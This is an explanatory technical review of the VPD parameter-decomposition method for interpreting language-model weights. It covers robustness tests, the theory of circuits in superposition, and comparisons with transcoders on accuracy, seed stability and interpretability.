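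Like SPD, VPD doesn't use the importances themselves as masks in training. Bushnaq and colleagues say that if it did, near-perfect predictions would be easy to get and would prove little. How well VPD prevents this kind of cheating depends on the masks used in training.

### What the decomposition contains

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split all 24 weight matrices in the model's four layers, six in each. In a forum post about the paper, they say these matrices hold 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, which is about 42%. The rest are in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, which the model also uses in reverse to turn its final activations into predictions.

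| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as alive here if its average importance was above one millionth. An average token had 205 subcomponents with importance above zero, which is about 2% of those alive, or eight to nine per matrix. When Bushnaq and colleagues instead counted only the subcomponents that became active at least once in a million tokens, the same decomposition had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive.

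On average, about 415 pieces survive per matrix, and each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. So the decomposition doesn't show more mechanisms than dimensions overall, although superposition would allow it. Some matrices may still have more pieces than their rank, since the pieces are spread very unevenly.

In the second layer's query matrix, only 15 of the 512 pieces stayed alive. The other 497 and the Delta-component make up the rest of the original matrix, but according to the scores, the model needs them on almost no tokens. If the scores are right, the model uses only a small part of that matrix. Otherwise, some of its mechanisms may be in pieces that nobody would think to examine.

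A commenter on the forum post objected that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, while important circuits, such as ones behind deception, might be active much of the time. A respondent answered that VPD did find two subcomponents that direct attention to the previous token, which the model uses almost everywhere. The respondent conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. If the circuits were used often but not on every token, the respondent said, separating them should lower the training loss, but the respondent wasn't sure that training could achieve this in practice.

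Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on the SimpleStories dataset. They found its components cleaner than those of the larger model, though its training text was much less varied.

### How well the pieces predict text

If the scores are correct, a network reduced to its needed pieces should predict text about as well as the original. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The target's loss of 2.71 is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.02 is equivalent to choosing among about 20.

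They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training that the target model needed to reach the same loss. All the masked results below leave out the Delta-components.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
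| Only pieces with importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every subcomponent at full strength, the loss is almost the same as the original model's, so the subcomponents nearly add up to the model even without the Delta-components. Removing all the subcomponents with an importance of zero raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. This should have had no effect, so those subcomponents must together contribute something to the predictions. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave the unneeded subcomponents at about half strength on average. Also removing the subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only another 0.01.

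The percentages look worse than the losses because a model improves quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end. The last row corresponds to the target after about 8,000 of its 100,000 training steps. The target also trained on many tokens for its size, nearly 800 per parameter, so even a small increase in loss probably cancels a large share of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% reported for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. Their result covers the whole model rather than one layer, which counts in its favour. But they caution that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about equally well, and GPT-4 is also much larger and more capable.

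Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a network that ranks the pieces by how much accuracy each one adds, instead of treating importance as nearly all or nothing. A researcher could then choose between a short, rough account of a prediction and a longer, more exact one.

### Robustness to longer attacks

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the new search for harmful masks the most important test. They ran it on a batch of 128 texts and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

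A model that gave the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Its KL divergence from the target would be roughly 8, assuming the target's predictions are about as uncertain as its loss implies. The masked network therefore becomes worse than uniform guessing somewhere between 80 and 160 steps. A longer search can still find the failure that motivated VPD, although VPD has made it harder to find.

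The masked network still works to some extent under the shorter, 20-step attack, and Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that its generated text was not entirely nonsensical. Training used only three attack updates per step, but these accumulated over time, so the decomposition had some protection against a search longer than the one in any single training step.

In the results at 160 and 320 steps, the search had to use the same values of $r$ for all 128 texts, so the damage is harder to dismiss as an accident of a few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that removing some sets of supposedly unneeded pieces drastically changes the output. They also say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model. They expect that much greater robustness is possible and call their present search method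 relatively primitive.

### Grouping subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into full components with a version of the description-length formula behind APD. They treat a group as active on a token whenever any of its members has an importance above 0.01. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ contains $r_i$ subcomponents and is active on $s_i$ tokens, the total cost is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \right)$$

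Each subcomponent starts in its own group, and the procedure merges two groups at a time. It ranks the possible mergers by how much each would lower the clustering objective, then picks one partly at random, because always taking the best could lead to a poor overall grouping. The best merger has an 18% chance of being chosen, and the top five together have a 63% chance. Merging continues until one group is left. Bushnaq and colleagues then use the groups from the point at which further mergers stopped lowering the objective.

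The setting $\alpha$ determines how often two pieces must be active together before merging them pays. For two subcomponents that are active equally often, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the probability that one is active when the other is. With 10,000 groups, an $\alpha$ of 60 would require the two to coincide about 90% of the time, while an $\alpha$ of 6.6 would require only 50%.

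One of the resulting components has a subcomponent in the second layer's value matrix and two in the third layer's, all active mainly on opening angle brackets. It spans layers, as APD's components were meant to, and no one picked its members by hand. But the procedure groups only subcomponents that are active on the same token. It could not group the matching query and key subcomponents in an induction circuit like the toy transformer's, because they are active on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully.

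Grouping after training has another drawback, because the search for harmful masks can then change each subcomponent separately. If A and B, which add and subtract 4, were two parts of one component, a single mask would weaken both equally and the output would stay at 10. Because the search can weaken one without the other, VPD has to mark both as important. Some of the 205 active pieces per token may therefore be active only because grouping comes last. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this makes much difference in practice, but suggest that a future method could group subcomponents during training.

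### What it cost, and the prospect of larger models

The decomposition used about a quarter as much text as the target model's original training, based on the settings listed in the paper's appendix. It ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 13.1 billion tokens. The target model had trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 texts of the same length, or 52.4 billion tokens.

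Each token cost far more to process, however, mainly because of the network that scores the pieces. Its size follows from the dimensions of its parts:

| Part of the scoring network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Eight transformer layers | 8 × (4 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 8,192) | 403 million |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
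| Total | | about 540 million |

The scoring network is therefore about eight times the size of the target model, and 19 times the size of the part that VPD decomposed. The computation needed to train a network is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes. On that basis, training the scoring network took about twice as much computation as training the target model. The masked runs, including those for the search, required additional computation.

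The subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, a little over four times as many as the 28 million weights they replace. With APD, 38,912 full-size components would have needed about 1.1 trillion. SPD's rank-one subcomponents therefore still save memory at this scale, and most of the resources now go into finding out which subcomponents each token needs.

Applying VPD to another model also takes trial and error. Bushnaq and colleagues say the settings that usually need the most tuning are the weight on the importance penalty, the learning rate, and the learning rate for the harmful masks. The number of starting pieces matters less. They recommend starting within about a factor of two of the number the model needs, although in this run they started with almost four times as many pieces as survived.

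In their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". In the paper, they are more cautious and expect larger models to reveal new faults. They also say that larger models will probably need a larger scoring network and that deeper ones may need more search steps. At the current ratio of eight to one, a model with 8 billion parameters would need a scoring network with 64 billion, though nobody has shown that the ratio must stay the same. The first outside test at a larger scale was discouraging. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on a single matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and the resulting pieces scored no better than chance on a test of interpretability.

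## A theoretical case: networks that hold more circuits than neurons

A long enough attack makes the masked version of the 67-million-parameter model predict worse than uniform guessing. This could mean that the decomposition is wrong or that the test is too strict. Researchers can't tell which from a trained language model, because nobody knows its true mechanisms. Several have instead designed networks that contain many known circuits (small networks with one job each) but too few neurons to keep them separate. In these networks, splitting the weights avoids one part of the superposition problem but not another.

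### How small circuits share neurons

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed an early version of the problem in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. A network receives many true-or-false features, only a few of them true at once, and must compute the AND of every pair in a single MLP layer with as few neurons as possible. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs. Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They concluded that the number of small networks that fit into a large one grows roughly with the large network's number of weights, not neurons.

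Doubling the width of two adjacent layers doubles their neurons but quadruples the weights between them. So a network may have far more circuits than activation dimensions and still have enough weights for all of them. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify and that the weights have to hold those bits, so "we can't have an overcomplete basis of task vectors". A weight decomposition should therefore never need more mechanisms than the network has weights, whereas an activation dictionary has to find more directions than there are dimensions. In that sense, decomposing weights instead of activations removes superposition. Even when a circuit is idle, however, its weights still act on any activations that reach them.

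Bushnaq and Mendel added a note in August 2025 saying that some of their mathematics was wrong. In networks with several layers, the noise grew too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected design that packs $T$ circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer, into a network with $D$ neurons per layer, where $D$ is smaller than $Td$. At most $z$ circuits may be active at once. The design copies each circuit neuron onto $S$ neurons of the large network and averages the copies to read its value. Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one of the large network's neurons.

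Suppose $S$ is 5, and an active circuit puts a value of 1 on a neuron that it shares with an idle circuit. The idle circuit's average is then 0.2 when it should be 0. The design assumes that errors this small don't affect idle circuits, for example because a negative bias keeps their ReLUs at zero.

The larger danger is that noise spreads from active circuits into idle ones and returns in the next layer. If nothing stopped it, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at every layer. With 1,000 circuits of ten neurons each in layers of 1,000 neurons, that factor is 3.2. The ReLUs prevent most of this growth because neurons used only by idle circuits stay at zero, so noise can travel only through neurons that an active circuit is using.

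### What limits the number of circuits

From the second layer onward, the typical error on an active circuit at layer $l$ is about

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}\;\frac{d}{D}$$

All $T$ circuits contribute to the error, even the idle ones, but the error grows only as the square root of $T$ because their contributions are uncorrelated and mostly cancel. To keep the error small on every input, $T$ has to stay below roughly $D^2/(z^2 d^2)$, ignoring logarithms and constant factors. For $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 10$ and one active circuit ($z = 1$), the limit is about 10,000 circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. The number of features a layer can store, without computing anything from them, can grow exponentially with its width.

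Other designs have similar limits. Adler and Shavit proved upper and lower bounds on the size of such networks in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, their design also comes close to quadratic capacity, by applying a threshold after every stage to remove noise. An earlier design by Hänni and colleagues can emulate logic circuits about $D^{1.5}$ wide.

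The constant factors matter a lot in practice. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected framework on a hand-coded network that performs many two-dimensional rotations. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004, where $T$ is the number of circuits, $d$ is the width of each circuit and $D$ is the width of the network. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of width ten, that allows only 40 circuits, fewer than the 100 that would fit without sharing neurons. Sharing fits more circuits only when the network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit.

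It is also unclear whether trained networks work this way. Bushnaq and Mendel say real networks probably don't use their exact construction, and that nobody knows whether real data is sparse enough to encourage anything like it. The hand-built designs mostly rely on sparse weights, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a network trained on the AND problem. This may be because the problem needs only one layer of computation, while the worst noise appears in the second layer. Preliminary experiments by Linda, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fit this explanation. In her one-layer toy models, each circuit connected to only a few neurons when she added noise to the inputs, but not otherwise.

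### The ping-pong network

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes how a network can avoid the noise altogether if exactly one circuit is active at a time. For example, eight working neurons can hold 64 circuits that each only pass a single number back and forth. Each circuit has its own pair of neurons, one where the number starts and one where it goes next, and there are 8 × 8 = 64 such pairs.

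The input contains a number on the starting neuron and labels for both neurons in the pair. In the next layer, the target neuron's label adds a huge negative bias to all the other working neurons, so their ReLUs set them to zero. The number arrives only at the target, multiplied by that circuit's weight. The following layer sends it back in the same way.

By the post's formula, the labels need 8 + 3 = 11 more neurons, for a total of 19. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same example in their VPD paper but give the width as 21, though the difference doesn't affect their argument. The post tests a similar design with 16,384 circuits of width eight in a network 1,280 neurons wide, but only for one layer.

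The eight working neurons in one layer connect to the eight in the next through 64 weights, and each weight belongs to exactly one circuit. The circuits share neurons but not these weights, so they should be easy to separate by splitting the weights. A smaller version with two working neurons and four circuits shows why a decomposition could still miss them. In this matrix, the column is the starting neuron and the row is the target:

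$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 5 & 7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The circuit from the first neuron to the second multiplies its number by 5. When it is active, the network needs the first piece on the right. That piece also sends twice the number to the first neuron, but the negative bias cancels this. The other piece reads from a neuron that holds zero, so removing all or part of it doesn't change the output. Each piece has rank one, although it contains two circuits. Splitting the matrix by rows works equally well, since each row is also a rank-one piece and every input needs only one of them.

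At full size, the same 64 weights can be split into eight columns, eight rows or 64 single entries. All three splits use rank-one pieces that add up to the original matrix and need one piece per input. Because the network has no noise, they also pass every removal test, so a stronger attack couldn't distinguish them. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the importance penalty alone doesn't favor breaking up a group of eight.

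The description-length formula behind APD would even give the groups a shorter description than single entries. Naming one of eight pieces takes 3 bits and naming one of 64 takes 6, while recording the piece's strength takes the same number of bits in both cases. VPD's frequency penalty has the opposite effect. If 640 inputs use the 64 circuits equally often, the penalty is about 45% lower for single entries than for columns or rows.

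### Noise that an adversary can select

Networks with noise have the opposite problem, because a strict removal test can reject the right decomposition. Suppose that $n$ idle circuits each push an output up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, with independent random signs $s_i$ of +1 or −1. The square of the total is

$$\Big(\sum_i s_i\,\varepsilon\Big)^2 = n\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2 \sum_{i \neq j} s_i s_j$$

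The products $s_i s_j$ are as often negative as positive, so the last term averages zero and the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. As in the earlier example of 100 unneeded pieces, an adversary keeps only the half that push upward, so the total becomes $n\varepsilon/2$. With 10,000 circuits and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the total is about 0.1 when the noise is random and 5 when an adversary selects the circuits. If the network can tolerate an error of 0.1, it can hold 10,000 idle circuits under random noise but only 200 when an adversary chooses among them.

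Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestricted adversary would therefore rule out decompositions they consider correct, including a split into the circuits that someone built into the network. To pass the test, VPD would have to mark many idle circuits as important, so its explanation of each input would no longer be short. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) similarly distinguishes reliability on random inputs from robustness against chosen ones. It also warns against relying on average errors. A layer can have an expected error rate below $10^{-21}$ and still fail on most inputs, presumably because a layer with enough outputs nearly always gets at least one wrong.

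If the robustness requirement is too weak, it allows false decompositions, like the earlier one in which only the last component makes the total correct. Bushnaq and colleagues give a version that works like a lookup table, with one invented component for each training input. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own input, but the set won't generalise to new inputs.

Random masks would probably expose such a crude fake, because components invented for other inputs would spoil the output if they stayed partly on. A decomposition whose pieces have small but systematic errors is harder to catch, because those errors can be hard to tell from selected noise by the size of the damage alone.

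### Sharing one mask across many inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues propose to set the required robustness by asking which pieces someone would realistically remove. In their example, a researcher who wants to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology picks pieces because they matter for biology, so the signs of those pieces' noise on a text about cooking would be random. A mask tuned to the noise on one text would also do little harm on others. This is why all the texts in a batch share the same mask values in evaluation. They would prefer one set of values for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation in training.

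The earlier sum gives a rough idea of how much protection this offers. Take the same 10,000 idle circuits and let the sign of each one's noise vary independently from input to input. Averaged over $N$ inputs, a circuit's push shrinks to about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{N}$. The adversary can still keep the circuits whose average happens to be positive, but gains less by doing so:

| Inputs sharing one mask | Average shift in the output |
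|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

Without selection, the noise on a single input is about 0.1. The selected shift falls below that level once about 1,600 inputs share the mask, or roughly one input for every six idle circuits. So a shared mask can prevent the adversary from exploiting random noise, but only if the batch is large enough relative to the number of pieces.

The robustness test on the language model used 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and about 10,000 subcomponents were alive. The test had plenty of independent inputs if each of the 65,536 tokens counts as one, but far too few if each text does. Neighbouring tokens have a lot in common, so the effective number is probably somewhere in between, and selected noise may still explain part of the collapse under long attacks. Repeating the attack with larger batches would help test this, because damage from selected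 noise should shrink as the batch grows, while damage from a systematic fault should not.

Sharing a mask can also hide real faults. If a piece has the wrong importance score on one text in a thousand, removing it barely changes the average error, so the search is unlikely to target it. Bushnaq and colleagues accept some errors of this kind. They say that idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, but that a description without them is much shorter and still "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". This seems reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model and can tolerate occasional unexpected behavior, but less so for someone looking for a mechanism that acts only on rare inputs.

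### Whether there is one right decomposition

The ping-pong network has at least three decompositions that can't be distinguished by their robustness, so the choice between them depends on how one measures simplicity. The frequency penalty selects the 64 single entries, which are also the circuits the designer intended. But Bushnaq and colleagues warn that rank may fail as a measure of simplicity in other ways that nobody has identified yet.

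One could also describe the ping-pong network's computation as a single rule: look up the weight for this pair of neurons, multiply, and send the result across. On that view, the network has one mechanism and a table of 64 numbers. A description of the weights in use doesn't capture the rule, because the labels and the ReLUs do the routing. A commenter on the post went further, suggesting that the input could carry a coded copy of a circuit's weights and the network could be a general-purpose emulator that runs whatever circuit it receives. The author agreed that this was a good argument against the way the post sets up the problem. Splitting the weights of such a network would reveal the parts of the emulator, which every input uses, rather than the circuits.

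*Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a blog post of admittedly untested ideas about SPD, questions how much it proves that the pieces add up to the weights. On its own, the post argues, this is a weak constraint, though it may do more in combination with sparsity and rank-one pieces. The post's main example is the kind of MLP used in Llama models, where neuron $i$ contributes

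$$p_i\,(u_i \cdot x)\,(v_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(v_i \cdot x)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the directions the neuron reads from, $p_i$ is the direction it writes to, and $\sigma$ is a function with values between 0 and 1. One can treat $\sigma$ as an importance score and the rest as one piece of a simpler layer without $\sigma$. The pieces add up exactly to that layer, so an ordinary MLP already counts as a faithful decomposition of a different network. The post concludes that faithfulness depends on how one writes the weights, and it leaves open whether a true decomposition exists.

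Training the same decomposition several times can show whether the losses favour one answer. With the importance penalty alone, one run on the ping-pong network could return columns and another could return rows. Adding the frequency penalty should make every successful run return the 64 entries, but that agreement would come from the choice of penalty as much as from the network.

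## Weights against activations on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD several times on the 67-million-parameter language model, as part of a wider comparison with transcoders. VPD showed less feature splitting than the transcoders and was about as interpretable. It also needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy, but not when the transcoders were trained for the same goal. VPD's results varied more between runs than those of ordinary transcoders.

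The comparison used cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, with dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents. The transcoders were probably well made, since Bart Bussmann, who trained them, helped invent BatchTopK, the rule they use to choose active latents. But the people who compared the methods also proposed VPD, and they trained the transcoders on 500 million tokens and VPD on 13.1 billion. They don't say whether more text would have helped the transcoders. The comparison also leaves out the attention layers, which hold a third of the weights that VPD decomposed.

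### Three ways to count active parts

In the main test, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A decomposition does well if it keeps the loss low with few active parts. Because a transcoder latent and a VPD subcomponent are different kinds of object, the team counted active parts in three ways.

The simplest count is the number of active parts per module, where a module is a whole MLP layer for a transcoder but a single weight matrix for VPD. This favours VPD, because each MLP layer has two matrices and the count covers only one. It also favours cross-layer transcoders, whose latents contribute to later layers without being counted there. The next count corrects both biases by including every active part that contributes to one MLP layer's output.

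The last count adds up the numbers stored in the active parts. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 numbers for one of its directions and 3,072 for the other, or 3,840 in total. A per-layer latent needs only 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A cross-layer latent in the first layer writes to all four layers and so also needs 3,840. If each method had 16 active parts per module, the three counts would be roughly as follows:

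| Method | Per module | Per MLP output | Numbers in all active parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 98,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 on average | 172,000 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 492,000 |

VPD had the lower loss at a given level of sparsity on all three counts, including the last, which is by far the least favorable to it.

However, the standard transcoders were trained to match the output of their own layer, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which is also what the test measured. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the comparison is arguably unfair to the transcoders.

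It is still better evidence than the comparison with the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10% of pretraining compute, which the VPD researchers treat with caution. An autoencoder leaves out its inactive latents completely, so the comparable VPD figure is 11.8%, not the 27% obtained with random masks.

### The same goal for both methods

To make the comparison fairer, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions, using KL divergence as VPD does. A transcoder's output is always slightly wrong, so later transcoders can receive either the original model's activations or the activations altered by earlier errors. They trained separate transcoders for each kind of input and tested all of them with both. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders.

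| Inputs during training | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

Under their training conditions, the best transcoders beat VPD. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, a per-layer transcoder given the original activations raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

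The transcoders failed badly under the other condition, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. An increase of 0.42 is equivalent to going from choosing among 15 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 23, while an increase of 2.9 is equivalent to going from 15 to more than 270.

Another set of per-layer transcoders was trained one at a time, with the rest of the model intact. These did best when they replaced a single layer, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. With all four in place, the loss rose by 0.56 to 0.99, because none had been trained to handle the others' errors.

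Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained on altered activations partly learns to correct the errors of the transcoders before it. Its good score is therefore weak evidence that it does what the original layer does. This seems right, since an accurate copy of a layer should work about equally well in all these tests.

It is less clear that VPD is stable because it uses the model's own weights. Training masks a random selection of matrices at a time, so VPD is trained on many mixtures of intact and altered layers. A transcoder trained on similar mixtures might also be more stable, but the VPD paper doesn't report training one.

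VPD's figures here are also hard to reconcile with its whole-model results. Removing every piece with an importance of zero from all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, yet the corresponding increase for the MLP layers alone is higher, and the paper doesn't explain why. Small differences between the methods may therefore depend on details of the evaluation, though those details could hardly account for loss increases of 2 or 3.

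### A decomposition that is only a lookup table

Feature splitting is the fault that parameter decomposition was most clearly designed to avoid. Bushnaq and colleagues use the lookup table described earlier, with one invented component $\theta_x$ for each training input $x$, to explain how it does so. One more component makes the total match the original weights $\theta$:

$$f(x \mid \theta_x) = f(x \mid \theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x$$

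Each $\theta_x$ gets an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ always gets 0. On paper, this is an excellent decomposition because the components add up exactly to the weights and every input needs only one of them.

Suppose the network has a single weight, 3, and there are three training inputs. The invented components could be 3, 3 and 3, with a remainder of −6, for a total of 3. On the first input, the first component alone correctly multiplies by 3. But if the second component stays on as well, the network multiplies by 6, and if the remainder also stays on, it multiplies by 0. According to the importance scores, neither addition should matter, so the decomposition fails the requirement that unneeded components can be removed in any combination. A decomposition with a single component of 3, needed on every input, meets the requirement.

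The same test detects less extreme splitting, such as the earlier example of a two-dimensional mechanism cut into many directions around a circle. Standard transcoder training has no equivalent test, because it never involves switching on a latent that should be off and checking the effect.

The argument applies only to a decomposition that passes the test, and VPD's decomposition of the language model fails it under long attacks. So whether that decomposition avoids splitting has to be settled partly by experiment.

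### What happens when there is more room

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many starting subcomponents as in the main run, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive at the end of each run, and accuracy and the number active per token also stayed about the same. With transcoders, almost every latent was alive at both dictionary sizes, so the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

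Here "alive" means active at least once in a million tokens, while the headline figure of about 10,000 counts subcomponents whose average importance is above one millionth. This difference doesn't explain the gap. Importance can't exceed 1, so any subcomponent that meets the headline definition should also be active more than once in a million tokens, and the headline count should be the smaller of the two. The capacity test may have ignored very weak activity, but the paper doesn't mention a threshold.

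In their advice on tuning, Bushnaq and colleagues say that a subcomponent's average importance is a much better guide to whether it is dead than the number of tokens on which it is active. Oddly, the capacity test used the token count. Either measure should still show whether the number of live subcomponents grows with capacity, and that number barely grew when capacity increased eightfold. They report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including the toy models and the SimpleStories model.

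A growing dictionary might be finding more features, which would not be a fault, or it might be splitting the ones it already had. One test is to compare the output directions of small and large decompositions, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. A latent with more than one match in the larger dictionary has probably split. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

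The 57.0% is good evidence that the transcoders split their latents. The 2.7% is weaker evidence that VPD doesn't split its subcomponents, because a subcomponent without two matches may have none at all. This is a serious possibility because even VPD runs of the same size have little in common.

### Agreement between runs

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms, a good method should find it with any random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD and four kinds of transcoder with five seeds each. They matched every latent or subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in another run, then averaged the similarities, so identical runs would score 1.

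| Method | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match layer outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 |
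| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

Before training, VPD's reading and writing directions score about 0.13, so training does bring the runs closer together. But a whole subcomponent consists of both directions, and the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions. Two subcomponents that score 0.5 on each direction score only 0.25 as a whole. After training, whole subcomponents average 0.28, far above the untrained score of 0.01 but far below the score for a typical transcoder.

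VPD's writing directions have an average best similarity of 0.48 between runs that differ only in their seed, so many subcomponents must fall short of the 0.5 needed for a single match, let alone two. This also explains the doubt about splitting. The capacity test doesn't depend on matching, so it is the better evidence against splitting.

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to compare VPD with the transcoders trained on final predictions, which do no better than VPD's separate directions. They argue that activations contain some noise from superposition that doesn't affect the output, so VPD needn't reproduce it. Matching every layer's activations puts more constraints on a method, but some of them are irrelevant to the output. In one run, they trained VPD with an extra loss for matching hidden activations. The error in those activations was 0.33, compared with 0.41 without the extra loss, so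 ordinary VPD already preserves most of what that loss would require.

That may explain the difference, but most researchers use transcoders trained to match layer outputs, and these are clearly more consistent across seeds than VPD. This is awkward for parameter decomposition, because disagreement between seeds was one of the main complaints about activation dictionaries. Two runs can evidently produce different components even though both sets must add up to the same weights.

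Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this disagreement matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally good sets of mechanisms rather than one true set, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than agreement. In the toy model with an inserted identity matrix, the disagreement is harmless because any number of different pairs of pieces add up to the same two-dimensional map. Grouping the pieces should then remove much of the disagreement, but in the language model it hardly did. The grouped components scored 0.32, although the team hadn't tuned the grouping carefully.

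Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in sparse autoencoders mostly matter little, and the same might be true of VPD's unstable subcomponents. The published averages don show whether it is, because they count a rarely used subcomponent as much as one used on nearly every token. Comparing only the most important subcomponents across seeds would be a fairly easy way to test this.

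### Finding the intruder

Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using a test called intruder detection. A language model judge is given several texts on which a latent or subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the intruder. If the active examples have something in common, such as an opening bracket, the intruder should be easy to spot. Guessing would score 20%. They drew intruders from the examples for other latents or subcomponents that were active about equally often, so that the judge couldn't rely on rarity.

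VPD's score depends heavily on what counts as active. When any importance above 0 counted, weak and apparently meaningless activity made the examples harder to recognise as a group. Raising the threshold to 0.1 made the score much better. VPD was then about as interpretable as transcoders trained to match layer outputs, and more interpretable than those trained on final predictions.

The threshold is reasonable because dropping pieces with importances between 0 and 0.1 raises the model's loss by only 0.01. But the paper describes no similar filtering for the transcoders, which might also have benefited from ignoring their weakest activations.

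Transcoders trained to match layer outputs had coherent latents but needed more active parts than VPD to reach the same accuracy. Those trained on final predictions could be more accurate than VPD, but their latents were less coherent and they failed when their inputs changed. The strongest result for VPD in this comparison is that a single decomposition did fairly well on both accuracy and coherence.

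The test measures only when a subcomponent is active, not what it does to the model. It also scores each subcomponent separately, so a decomposition could get a perfect score even if all its subcomponents responded to the same thing.

### An outside comparison

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of these experiments on the same model. The closest is the work of Cao and colleagues, who compared VPD with transcoders on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They were proposing a method of their own, so they also had a stake in the result. Their intruder test used four real examples and one intruder, with 200 pieces from each decomposition:

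| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD, any importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

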